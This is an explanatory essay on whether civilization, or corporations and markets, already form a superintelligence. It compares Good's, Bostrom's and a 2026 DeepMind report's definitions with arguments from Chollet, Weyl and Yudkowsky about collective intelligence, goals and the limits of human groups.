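# Is Civilization a Superintelligence? Collective Intelligence, Optimisation Without Goals and the Missing Utility Function

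## What the question asks and the terms it needs

No one person could design and build a Boeing 747, and probably no one person has ever understood the whole of one in detail. The long-haul passenger aircraft, which first flew in 1969, has about six million parts, according to NASA's *Boeing 747 History*. FlightGlobal reports that half of the parts in the later 747-400 are fasteners, and that the first aircraft required 75,000 engineering drawings. A draughtsman who finished one drawing every working day would need about 300 years to complete them, and would still have to mine the bauxite, cast the alloys and build the engines. According to Boeing's *Our Company*, the firm employs more than 182,000 people and its suppliers employ hundreds of thousands more, though many of them have nothing to do with airliners.

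Something did design and build it, though, whether one calls that Boeing, Boeing and its suppliers, or the economy and the science that they all drew on. The further one follows the supply chain, the harder it is to stop short of humanity as a whole. Some writers conclude that humanity, organised in this way, is already a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The word normally refers to a hypothetical AI, and writers disagree on whether such a system must outperform an average person, the best expert or everybody working together. Whether civilization qualifies depends a good deal on that choice, and on how one defines several other terms that people in this debate use loosely.

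### The basic terms

*Civilization* means all people together with their institutions, markets, stored knowledge and machines, taken as one system. For the 747, that includes the engineers, the airworthiness inspectors, the aerodynamics textbooks, the wind tunnels and the price of aluminium. Treating all this as one system is a choice, and it isn't obviously right. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) faced the same problem with computers in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined machines communicating so closely that they would act as a single machine, and thought it "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He thought human committees were at a disadvantage because their members have to communicate by talking.

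*Collective intelligence* is the problem-solving ability of a group, as distinct from that of its members. Four friends may finish a crossword that none of them could finish alone, because one knows opera and another knows rivers. But a committee can easily be worse at solving problems than its cleverest member would be alone.

*Optimisation* is a process that reliably moves a system towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points. For example, a card-sorting machine puts a pack into the same order from any of about 8 × 10^67 possible starting orders. We can call this optimisation without assuming that the machine wants sorted cards.

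An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of what it expects them to bring about. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent represents and selects its actions to reach. A driver whose goal is to be at the airport by nine hears on the radio that a bridge is closed, and leaves the motorway ten miles before it. A river also gets round obstacles and reliably reaches the sea, but nothing in it represents the sea. The river has a *tendency*, meaning a direction in which a system reliably moves, whether or not anything in it aims there. Many cases don't fit clearly with either the driver or the river. Good gave the example of homing missiles, which already behave as if they were motivated, in answer to the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel no pleasure or pain.

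A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Suppose a café customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. Assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water reproduces her choices. If she instead chose water over tea, no numbers could reproduce her choices, because water's number would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than coffee's, and coffee's higher than water's. She could still order drinks, but she would not have a utility function.

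### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Much of the later discussion of superintelligence derives from a definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which appeared three years after Good's remarks on committees. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that people would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

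Good had already outlined a route in his 1962 paper. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. They would educate this second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's standard is one man at a time, however clever. Boeing's engineers together surpass every individual at designing aircraft, though surpassing individuals in "all the intellectual activities" is a much stricter requirement. The standard also leaves a gap in his argument, because computers, like airliners, are designed by teams with an industry behind them. A machine cleverer than any one engineer might still be a worse designer than the organisation that built it, and then the next generation would not follow automatically.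 Good expected linked machines to communicate faster than committees, which is perhaps a partial answer, but the explosion as he stated it needs a machine, or a group of machines, that outperforms the human group.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage at length and added other ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. The idea that people and machines could jointly form a superhuman intelligence therefore dates back at least to 1993, although Vinge put the event in the future.

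Neither writer wrote much about what intelligence is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that Good's claim reads most naturally if there is a single, unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies coherently to machines. To include civilization in the comparison, we need a concept that also covers civilizations.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

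The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence broadly enough to cover any system. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys existing definitions for common features. Intelligence is usually treated as a property of an individual agent interacting with its surroundings. It is related to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when the objective or the surroundings change. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the one-line definition drawn from these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

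They illustrate the parts with a game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed in each round, and before they land the player guesses whether none, one or two will come up heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins and the payout system are the environment, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess one every round, which wins an average of 50 cents. If the coins are biased enough, another guess pays better. For example, guessing two becomes the best policy when each coin has more than a two-thirds chance of landing heads. An intelligent player will notice the bias and switch.

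The mathematical version extends this to every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum Υ is the agent's intelligence.

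Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent, since it contains so much knowledge, and answer that knowledge counts only if something can use it effectively for a purpose. On this view, civilization's stored knowledge would add to its intelligence only through what people and machines do with it.

But the definition presupposes a goal. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent could perhaps be intelligent with no objective to apply its intelligence to, though nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. Presupposing a goal is harmless for a chess player, since everyone knows what winning is. It is a problem for civilization because there are two ways to supply the goal. In the formal framework, the goal is part of the environment. Whoever sets up the game decides what earns reward, and the agent can be anything that turns a history of signals into a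 next action, even a fixed rule that always guesses one head in a coin-tossing game. An observer can then score civilization at curing diseases or making steel without deciding whether civilization is trying to do either. Yet Legg and Hutter also write that intelligence comes into effect when the agent has an objective that it actively pursues. Whether civilization has such an objective is a fact about civilization, and an observer cannot settle it by choosing what to measure.

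Some later writers question whether intelligence needs goals. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls the requirement debatable, and *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) starts from the Legg-Hutter definition to show that it is problematic.

Letting the observer pick the goals also has a drawback, because the result depends on which goals are picked. Legg and Hutter remark, about tests for animals, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by number of offspring. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues more generally that every definition of artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at or above the human level, depends on assumptions about which goals are worthwhile. A civilization looks brilliant if it is scored on steel output, but a good deal less so if it is scored on avoiding wars that nearly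 all its members would rather not fight.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". *Cognitive ability* is skill at reasoning, learning and problem-solving, leaving aside tools, energy and other resources. *Goal-achieving ability* is the power to bring about a wide range of outcomes, counting tools, energy and organisation as well as reasoning. Vinding uses the first term for individual minds, but it can also describe a group if its tools are left out. Cognitive ability is only part of goal-achieving ability, because a task such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon also takes rockets and fuel. Vinding thinks much of the disagreement about the future of AI comes from different views of how large that part is, and so of how much would change if machines surpassed people in reasoning alone.

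He has a historical reason for distinguishing the two. Human brains do not seem to have become significantly bigger or more advanced over the last 20,000 years, but people can collectively do far more than they could then. He attributes most of the gain to tools and accumulated culture.

The 747 shows how "civilization is superintelligent" can be true in the sense of achieving goals but doubtful in the sense of reasoning well. Civilization can carry several hundred people across an ocean overnight. No individual could do that, however intelligent, because one person alone lacks the factories and fuel. In the goal-achieving sense, then, civilization is so far ahead of any person that the claim is nearly trivial. But the aircraft is only weak evidence that the engineers, considered apart from those resources, reason better together than the best of them does alone. A large part of what the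 organisation added was labour, and 75,000 drawings are much easier to divide among a few thousand people than one hard proof. The engineers may well have reasoned better together too, by pooling what they knew and catching one another's mistakes, but we can't tell that from the finished aircraft.

The two senses are easy to confuse. The forum post *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, takes "superintelligent" to mean simply "more intelligent than", and argues that markets are superintelligent because they produce more than unorganised people would. The conclusion follows from that measure, but by the same measure a market becomes more intelligent when a wet spring improves the harvest.

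### Three questions and four positions

There are three questions here, and answering one does not settle the others. Is civilization capable enough, in its reasoning as well as its output, to count as a superintelligence? Does it have goals, or only tendencies? Does its growth count as an intelligence explosion?

A group can have goals without being superintelligent, as a parish council does, and civilization might be enormously capable without aiming at anything. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, from a *speed explosion*, which is a rapid increase in computational resources. A civilization that adds people and computers without improving how they think has more resources but is perhaps no more intelligent. Thorstad likewise requires anyone who predicts an intelligence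 explosion to say first which quantity is growing. The choice matters because income, population and reasoning ability have had very different histories.

There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that civilization is already superintelligent. The economist E. Glen Weyl holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong finds it in humanity's collective brain. The second is that civilization is not superintelligent, which follows if one adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The third is that civilization optimises, in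 that it moves reliably towards certain outcomes, but has no goals. The fourth is that civilization is an agent or could become one. In *The other superintelligence*, for example, DeWitt attributes more intelligence, goal-seeking and agency to human groups than to single people.

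## The case that civilization is already superintelligent

Most people who think civilization is already superintelligent have said so in a talk or a few lines of an essay, and they seldom set out the argument in full. Pieced together from what they say, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is whatever solves problems and achieves goals.
2. People, tools and institutions solve most problems together. Hardly anyone solves an important one alone.
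3. Together they far exceed any individual in nearly every field.
4. So the combination of people, tools and institutions is a superintelligence.

The first premise is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) summarises Vinding's view that this ability is what we actually care about when we talk about intelligence. The 747 is a good example of the second premise. It also supports the third, as long as we compare civilization with one person at a time, as Good did.

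Some defenders support the third premise by pointing out how little individuals know. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas writes that "humanity is already collectively superintelligent" while individual humans are only "smart-ish". He cites a 2006 study by Lawson in which most people could not draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned a bicycle and rode it often. They did just as poorly when they only had to pick the right drawing. But these results describe typical people, and the third premise requires civilization to outperform a bicycle mechanic too, who would presumably get every part right.

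### The same brains with better scaffolding

Vinding's comparison of people today with their ancestors is better evidence for the second premise. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison at Stanford when an audience member asked whether the prospect of making something smarter than any human scared him. Altman (2024), in *Smart AI and Society*, replied that of course it did, but that people had already become dramatically more capable than their great-great-grandparents with almost no biological change. He attributed the difference to "scaffolding", the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and adds to. He concluded that "society is an AGI as far as you can tell" because this scaffolding exists between people and not in any one brain.

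Altman put it more carefully in an essay from the same year, quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*: "in an important sense, society itself is a form of advanced intelligence". He did not call society a superintelligence. According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, the essay treats superintelligence as something that might arrive within that time. At Stanford, Altman also hedged about what had improved, saying that we are much smarter than our ancestors "in some sense", or at least more capable. Greater capability is enough for the argument if we accept its first premise, but it doesn't show that anything reasons better than it used to.

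François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more radical version of the argument in a 2017 essay on why he thought an intelligence explosion was impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay to dispute it. Chollet asks us to imagine a gifted child born 10,000 years ago. The child would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. He also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over their surroundings, though he thinks they would if brains mattered most. He concludes that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", in its books, computers,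 mathematics and science. On his account, our brains are modules in that larger system, which has long been improving itself.

Other writers have reached similar views. In *Communal Intelligence*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) attributes human effectiveness to communal intelligence, which he ties to language. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people differ from other animals mainly in how faithfully they learn from one another, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises Henrich's view as the claim that the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than the individual mind.

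Agüera y Arcas also quotes a description of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle naked and without tools and come out three days later with baskets of fruit, nuts and small game. Few New Yorkers could do that, and most could not survive for long without other people's work. Yet New York can do many things that the Pirahã cannot. If a city gains abilities while its inhabitants lose some of theirs, it is hard to attribute the gain to more capable individuals.

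These comparisons show that brains alone do not explain what people can now do. Chollet argues for the stronger conclusion that brains matter much less than what surrounds them, but MIRI seems right to test that claim against other species. A chimpanzee's brain is also one part of a larger system, yet humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees.

MIRI's other example is the board game Go. People store their knowledge of Go in records of old games and in other players' minds, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself, without any of those records, and reached a level well above the best human players. So a single machine could replace at least one body of knowledge that a whole culture had built up. Vinding replies, writing about a successor program, that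 such a machine runs on hardware and algorithms that many people developed over decades. That seems a fair point about who deserves credit for the program. But Chollet's argument would have led us to look outside the machine for the skill at Go, and civilization did not need to supply that skill.

### The Sumerian scribe

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that human intelligence was collective from the start. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate, so each person did not have to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy turned this social intelligence into institutions, which can coordinate people for longer than any participant could.

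This is a problem for the third premise, because it is no longer clear whom civilization exceeds. An ordinary adult has received a language, an education and the habit of writing things down from civilization, so civilization is partly on both sides of the comparison. It easily exceeds a person without these things, but such a person would hardly resemble anyone alive. Evans and his co-authors accept something like this, and say that it is unclear what "human scale" means.

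They illustrate their view with a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its macroeconomic function, and write that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was".

Suppose the scribe works at a temple storehouse. He records barley when it arrives from the fields and when it leaves as rations for weavers and canal diggers. He knows the signs and the measures, and he can add up a column. Other scribes do the same elsewhere, and an official compares their totals before deciding how much grain to keep as seed. As a result, thousands of people who grow no food can eat between harvests. The scribe could do his job well without knowing any of this, even if he believed that the purpose of counting barley was to please the gods.

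The example shows that a system can do something that one of its participants does not understand. That is not enough to show that the system is intelligent, since a kidney regulates blood pressure without any of its cells understanding it. Also, if the official designed the accounts and knew what they were for, perhaps the intelligence was his and the scribes only helped him use it.

I think the example works best if there was no such official. If the rules built up over generations, as each scribe copied his predecessor and occasionally changed something after a bad year, the accounts might work better than anything their users could have designed, and no clever individual would deserve the credit. But natural selection produces a kidney in the same way, and people disagree about whether to call natural selection intelligent. The word "functionally" matters a good deal to the claim. Judged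 by results alone, the system outperforms the scribe, whether or not any part of it understands grain.

The same authors also report that AI reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 tackle hard problems by simulating a debate between several perspectives. They deliberately amplified the debate and report that this confirmed its contribution to accuracy. The finding supports their claim that good reasoning has the form of an argument between people. It is weaker support for crediting intelligence to groups, because one model generates all the perspectives.

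### Which system is superintelligent?

Defenders agree that something larger than a person is superhumanly intelligent, but they differ on what it is. For the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam, it is organisations. In 2010 he replied to people who expected greater-than-human intelligence to transform the world suddenly, and Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the reply at length. Naam said that such intelligences were already all around us. He described them as groups of people who collaborate, often electronically and nearly always with software and large online stores of knowledge, and who advance science and technology in ways that no unaided individual could. One of his examples is Intel, whose chips help its engineers design better chips. In a later debate with Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam called corporations "semi-autonomous super-human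 intelligences" that work towards their own growth.

In Naam's account, many superintelligences compete with one another. Chollet has in mind a single system made up largely of science and technology, and Altman means something similar by the infrastructure of society. Weyl is more interested in social institutions. He told an audience at Harvard that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individuals lack, and Columbia's Data Science Institute (2025) includes markets in its account of his view. Harvard Gazette reports that he also asked the audience to think of superintelligence in terms of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that all living things and their environment form one self-regulating system. That system includes forests and oceans as well as people, so it is much larger than civilization.

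These differences affect the third premise. Intel is much better than any person at making microprocessors, but nobody would expect it to settle a border dispute or write an opera. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, by AISafety.info, therefore calls corporations superintelligent "only in a limited sense". The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* credits organisations with intelligence because economists can model them as having preferences and because they have a lot of optimisation power. But it records an objection by the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought that organisations were less versatile than human beings. A defender can avoid this objection by applying the claim to the whole of civilization, which makes microprocessors and writes operas. But it is harder to see civilization as one thing with all these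 abilities, rather than as many things with one ability each.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, and says that we can only understand a problem-solving ability in relation to a particular problem. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his site The Technium that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If they are right, civilization cannot be smarter than humans, although it can still be better at particular tasks, such as making steel.

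### Whose intelligence is it?

The argument's weakest premise, missing from the list above, is that when people and tools solve a problem together, the intelligence responsible belongs to the combination. Boeing's engineers needed one another, but it is a further step to say that Boeing has an intelligence of its own in addition to that of each engineer.

One can reject this step by defining "intelligence" more narrowly. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw much the same distinction as Vinding, but they reserve "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and call the wider ability "techne". In their terms, civilization has a great deal of techne, and the question of its intelligence hardly arises. This doesn't refute the defenders, whose own conclusion depends partly on choosing a broad definition in the first premise.

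Although MIRI is one of the main critics of Chollet's argument, it has no objection in principle to crediting a group with intelligence. Its reply to Chollet says it matters little whether we think of a computing system as a hundred agents or as one, provided that it seems from outside to behave in a coherent, goal-directed way. That is a demanding condition, and civilization may not meet it.

Weyl's idea of common knowledge gives the defenders a more positive argument. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every spectator can see that the emperor is naked, but each keeps admiring the clothes until a child laughs in public. Nobody learns anything new about the emperor from the laugh, but the crowd can now stop pretending. A list of what each spectator knew about the emperor would not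 show this change. Someone who credits only individuals with intelligence can reply that each spectator did learn what the others had seen. But this knowledge was useful only because of how the spectators were connected.

A more basic objection is that things without intelligence can also outdo people. Legg and Hutter's library holds more facts than anyone can remember. A river delta sorts millions of tons of sediment by size, dropping the sand first and carrying the finest clay out to sea, which no person could do by hand. If civilization's output is evidence of intelligence, we need to explain why the delta's output is not.

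The defenders could answer that the delta does only one thing, whereas civilization does nearly everything. I don't think breadth is enough on its own. A library, a delta and a pocket calculator together outdo people at several things, but putting them on one list doesn't create an intelligence.

Weyl gave a better answer when he was asked after his talk how he defined intelligence for technological systems. He said that it mattered less whether a system completed a task in a human-like way than whether it monitored its own functioning and responded to incoming information with an internal logic. A library fails this test unless we count the librarians. A delta responds to a flood, but it doesn't monitor how well it is sorting sediment or correct its mistakes. The scribe's storehouse passes if the temple uses the tablets to cut rations early after a poor harvest, because the system is then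 responding to information about itself, but not if the scribes go on issuing the usual rations until the barley runs out.

Parts of civilization clearly pass. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised it until it failed. They traced the cause to metal fatigue, and the designers of later airliners made use of what they had found. Weyl's own example is *kaizen*, the Japanese system in which factory workers receive selected information about the wider production process and use it to improve their own step. No worker can learn everything that goes into a car, so somebody has to judge what each of them most needs to know. (That somebody is usually a manager, and a sceptic could give the credit to him.)

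This is the defenders' best reply, but it makes the conclusion harder to reach. The systems that most clearly monitor and correct themselves, such as companies and air-accident investigators, are each good at a limited range of tasks. Civilization as a whole has the range, but it is much less clear that it monitors itself. Weyl seems to accept this. Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), says that religions, corporations, markets and democracies are already superintelligences, but it describes a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" of people, their environment and their machines as something we could become.

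## The case that civilization falls short of superintelligence

According to Harvard Gazette, Weyl calls institutions superintelligent because they let large communities achieve goals that people could not achieve without them. Few people who deny that civilization is superintelligent would dispute that these institutions add a great deal, but they disagree with Weyl about what to compare civilization with. Weyl compares people who have institutions with people who lack them, while his opponents reserve "superintelligence" for something that goes far beyond what people can already do with their institutions and tools.

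### Speed, quality and collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a detailed simulation of a human brain, run on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

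A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom means a gap at least as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. More time would not enable a chimpanzee to do algebra, and neither would the help of a thousand other chimpanzees.

Civilization most resembles *collective superintelligence*, the form in which many smaller intellects together vastly outperform any current cognitive system. Bostrom is willing to treat firms, countries and even humankind as collective intelligences, but he thinks any of them would need extreme enhancement to reach this level. Neither a 50 per cent larger population nor a teaching method that fitted six hours of school into four would be enough.

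Bostrom imagines a planet that would count as a superintelligence, MegaEarth, which has our methods of communication and coordination but a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion has the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 such people are alive there at once, and Bostrom expects them to produce new ideas very quickly. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 discussion from an online reading group on the book, doubted this because Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not given us a thousand recognised Mozarts. The commenter blamed the way we organise science, which cannot notice or spread so many good ideas. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million times as many people would make far fewer than a million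 times as many discoveries.

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to vastly exceed every current cognitive system, so present-day civilization, which is itself one of those systems, cannot qualify. He acknowledges that he set this threshold by the standards of the early twenty-first century. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age, and he thinks that this growth alone could justify regarding humanity as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. He adds that language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, raised collective intelligence so much that another boost of similar size would produce a collective superintelligence today. He could therefore accept most of what Altman and Chollet say about how far civilization has come, though he measures from a later starting point.

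Bostrom separates intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as getting the important things approximately right. An organisation could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet fail to guard against a catastrophe and collapse after a short burst of growth. He would still call it a collective superintelligence if it had solved enough intellectual problems before then. By his definition, foolish behaviour such as war and pollution is therefore not evidence that civilization falls short of superintelligence.

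### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

Bostrom leaves "vastly" for the reader to interpret. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, is more specific. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A collective's performance here means the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. The report uses collectives partly to avoid having to define where an individual ends, since one AI may run as millions of copies.

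This definition has a problem, because people achieve more as their tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so no machine could count as superhuman if humans were allowed to use it.

Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing the date and the resources. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people, about as many as in a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with only the technology and cultural artifacts available in 2010. An ASI must at least outperform such groups reliably, and do the same work perhaps ten or more times faster. They also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved its performance. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition, partly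 because it sets a higher bar and partly because people would still have to get worthwhile outputs, by their own judgment, from the system.

Civilization cannot exceed the best that people could hypothetically do together, because anything it does is something that people have done together, usually with worse coordination than the definition allows. The fixed date does allow a small exception. Civilization in 2026 has many more people and newer tools than the imagined group, so it can beat the group at some problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with the program AlphaFold. But to meet the standard, it would have to beat the group at virtually everything, and finish in about a year.

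More people would help only up to a point. *Parallel tasks* can be divided among many workers at once, whereas *serial tasks* need each step finished before the next. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a project is serial, and that we put *N* times as many equally fast people on it. The time needed falls to

s + (1 − s)/N

of what it was. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.) If a fifth of the experts' work is serial, a hundred times as many people would cut ten years to just over two. If more than a tenth of it is serial, no number of extra people could finish within a year. They would have to take each step faster. Some steps would hold up a superintelligence too, as another commenter in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out, because a drug developer who wants to know how patients fare after several years has to wait several years. A faster mind would save time on the steps that consist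 of thinking.

Machines already speed up some of those steps. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Civilization includes its machines, so its speed no longer depends only on how fast people work. By the same reasoning, if somebody built an ASI tomorrow, civilization would contain a superintelligence. That would hardly support the claim of defenders such as Weyl and Chollet, who think that people and institutions made civilization superintelligent long ago. A fair test of their claim therefore has to leave out advanced AI.

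### Limits that civilization shares with a corporation

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has described in more detail what human groups lack. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he takes the properties he expects advanced AI to have and considers which of them corporations share. He grants that corporations, because they consist of people, have general intelligence, understand the wider situation they operate in, and can predict and deceive other people. He finds them lacking in other respects, but the limits of firms need not apply to humanity as a whole.

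The difference between parallel and serial work does apply to both. Yudkowsky accepts that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he argues that if a company of Microsoft's size had to play Go in 2010, when the best players were still human, it would probably not play much better than its strongest player, so it would lose to the world champion. His other example is Kasparov's victory over "the World" at chess. Civilization has an advantage over such a company because the world champion is one of its members and it has no outside opponent to lose to. But without computers, it would still play only about as well as the champion.

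Similar limits apply outside games. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could write a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Civilization included Proust and Einstein, as well as the publishers and universities that made their work known. But in these cases its best performance was one person's work, which is a poor basis for calling it superhuman.

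Speed also limits both. According to AISafety.info, no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute. Groups can seem to react quickly when they have done their thinking beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, just as people would if they saw someone taking their own gum. But the company's cleverness lies in having put the employee there with the right instructions and incentives, which may have taken months or years to work out.

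A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that we do not know how far clever organisation could go, and that many people could perhaps be arranged to imitate a greater mind and gain its depth or even its speed. Gaining depth may be possible, because people can in principle carry out by hand any computation that a computer can, but somebody would first have to find the right program for them to follow. Gaining speed is much less plausible. Bostrom puts a modern processor at about two billion cycles per second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need more than 60 years to do that many steps, and extra people would help only with steps that could be done at the same time.

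An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you cannot find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it has chosen. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* illustrates this with a chess program playing an ordinary person. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the person should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Nobody assumes this about a corporation's apparent mistakes. Share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake had continued because those investors could not profit by correcting it.

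This example also counts against civilization, perhaps more heavily. The investors and the company both belong to civilization, so one part of it knew about the mistake while another part kept making it. The same commenter points out that we cannot pay a market to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that nobody could propose a better design.

Bad results don't necessarily show bad strategy, though. The world would be better off if every country spent less on weapons, but that is not a strategy until somebody explains how to get each government to agree while it distrusts the others. A corporation's board can often correct a mistake with one vote, and humanity has no board. Instrumental efficiency also presupposes a goal. We can ask whether Boeing could earn more by doing something else, but to ask whether civilization could do better, we first need to know what, if anything, it is trying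 to do.

An inefficient civilization might still be a superintelligence. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. That seems too quick, since a system could greatly exceed human performance in nearly every field and still make an occasional mistake that a person could spot. According to a reply on the same page, efficiency is relative, so an institution can be efficient relative to some rivals but not others. By that standard, civilization is rather efficient at making steel, since a member of the public is unlikely to find an improvement.

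The last shared limit is on redesign, because almost all of a corporation's thinking takes place in human brains and the company cannot change how they work. Yudkowsky says that crude attempts at something similar tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI might be able to improve its own algorithms at a much lower level. Civilization has done more than any firm to improve the people in it, mainly by teaching them to read and calculate, but a schoolchild today learns with much the same kind of brain as a Sumerian scribe. This limit still seems the least likely on the list to last, because civilization can build new kinds of thinking unit, and Genewein and colleagues say that the use of AI to automate AI research has only just begun.

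### Limits that apply mainly to corporations

A corporation has to deal with other corporations of equal size, governments, and the public. As Yudkowsky notes, these consist of people who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as intelligent. Its managers can also go to prison for what they do on its behalf. Civilization has no such rivals on Earth.

Civilization includes the rivals that hold Boeing back, so they do not limit its power from outside, but this does not mean it can do whatever it likes. Yudkowsky says that people inside a corporation do not always work toward the same ends. This is much more true of humanity, which has no employment contracts to hold it together, so coordination is harder for civilization than for a firm.

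*Epistemic efficiency* is the counterpart of instrumental efficiency for beliefs. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that the share prices of large corporations are efficient in this sense but the corporations themselves are not, which is why a share price often falls after the company does something stupid. The stock market is part of civilization but not of any one company, so civilization has access to better estimates than the company does, though only of things that people trade or bet on. No comparable market exists for whether a physical theory is true, and civilization's other institutions for forming beliefs, such as universities and newspapers, do not come close to this standard.

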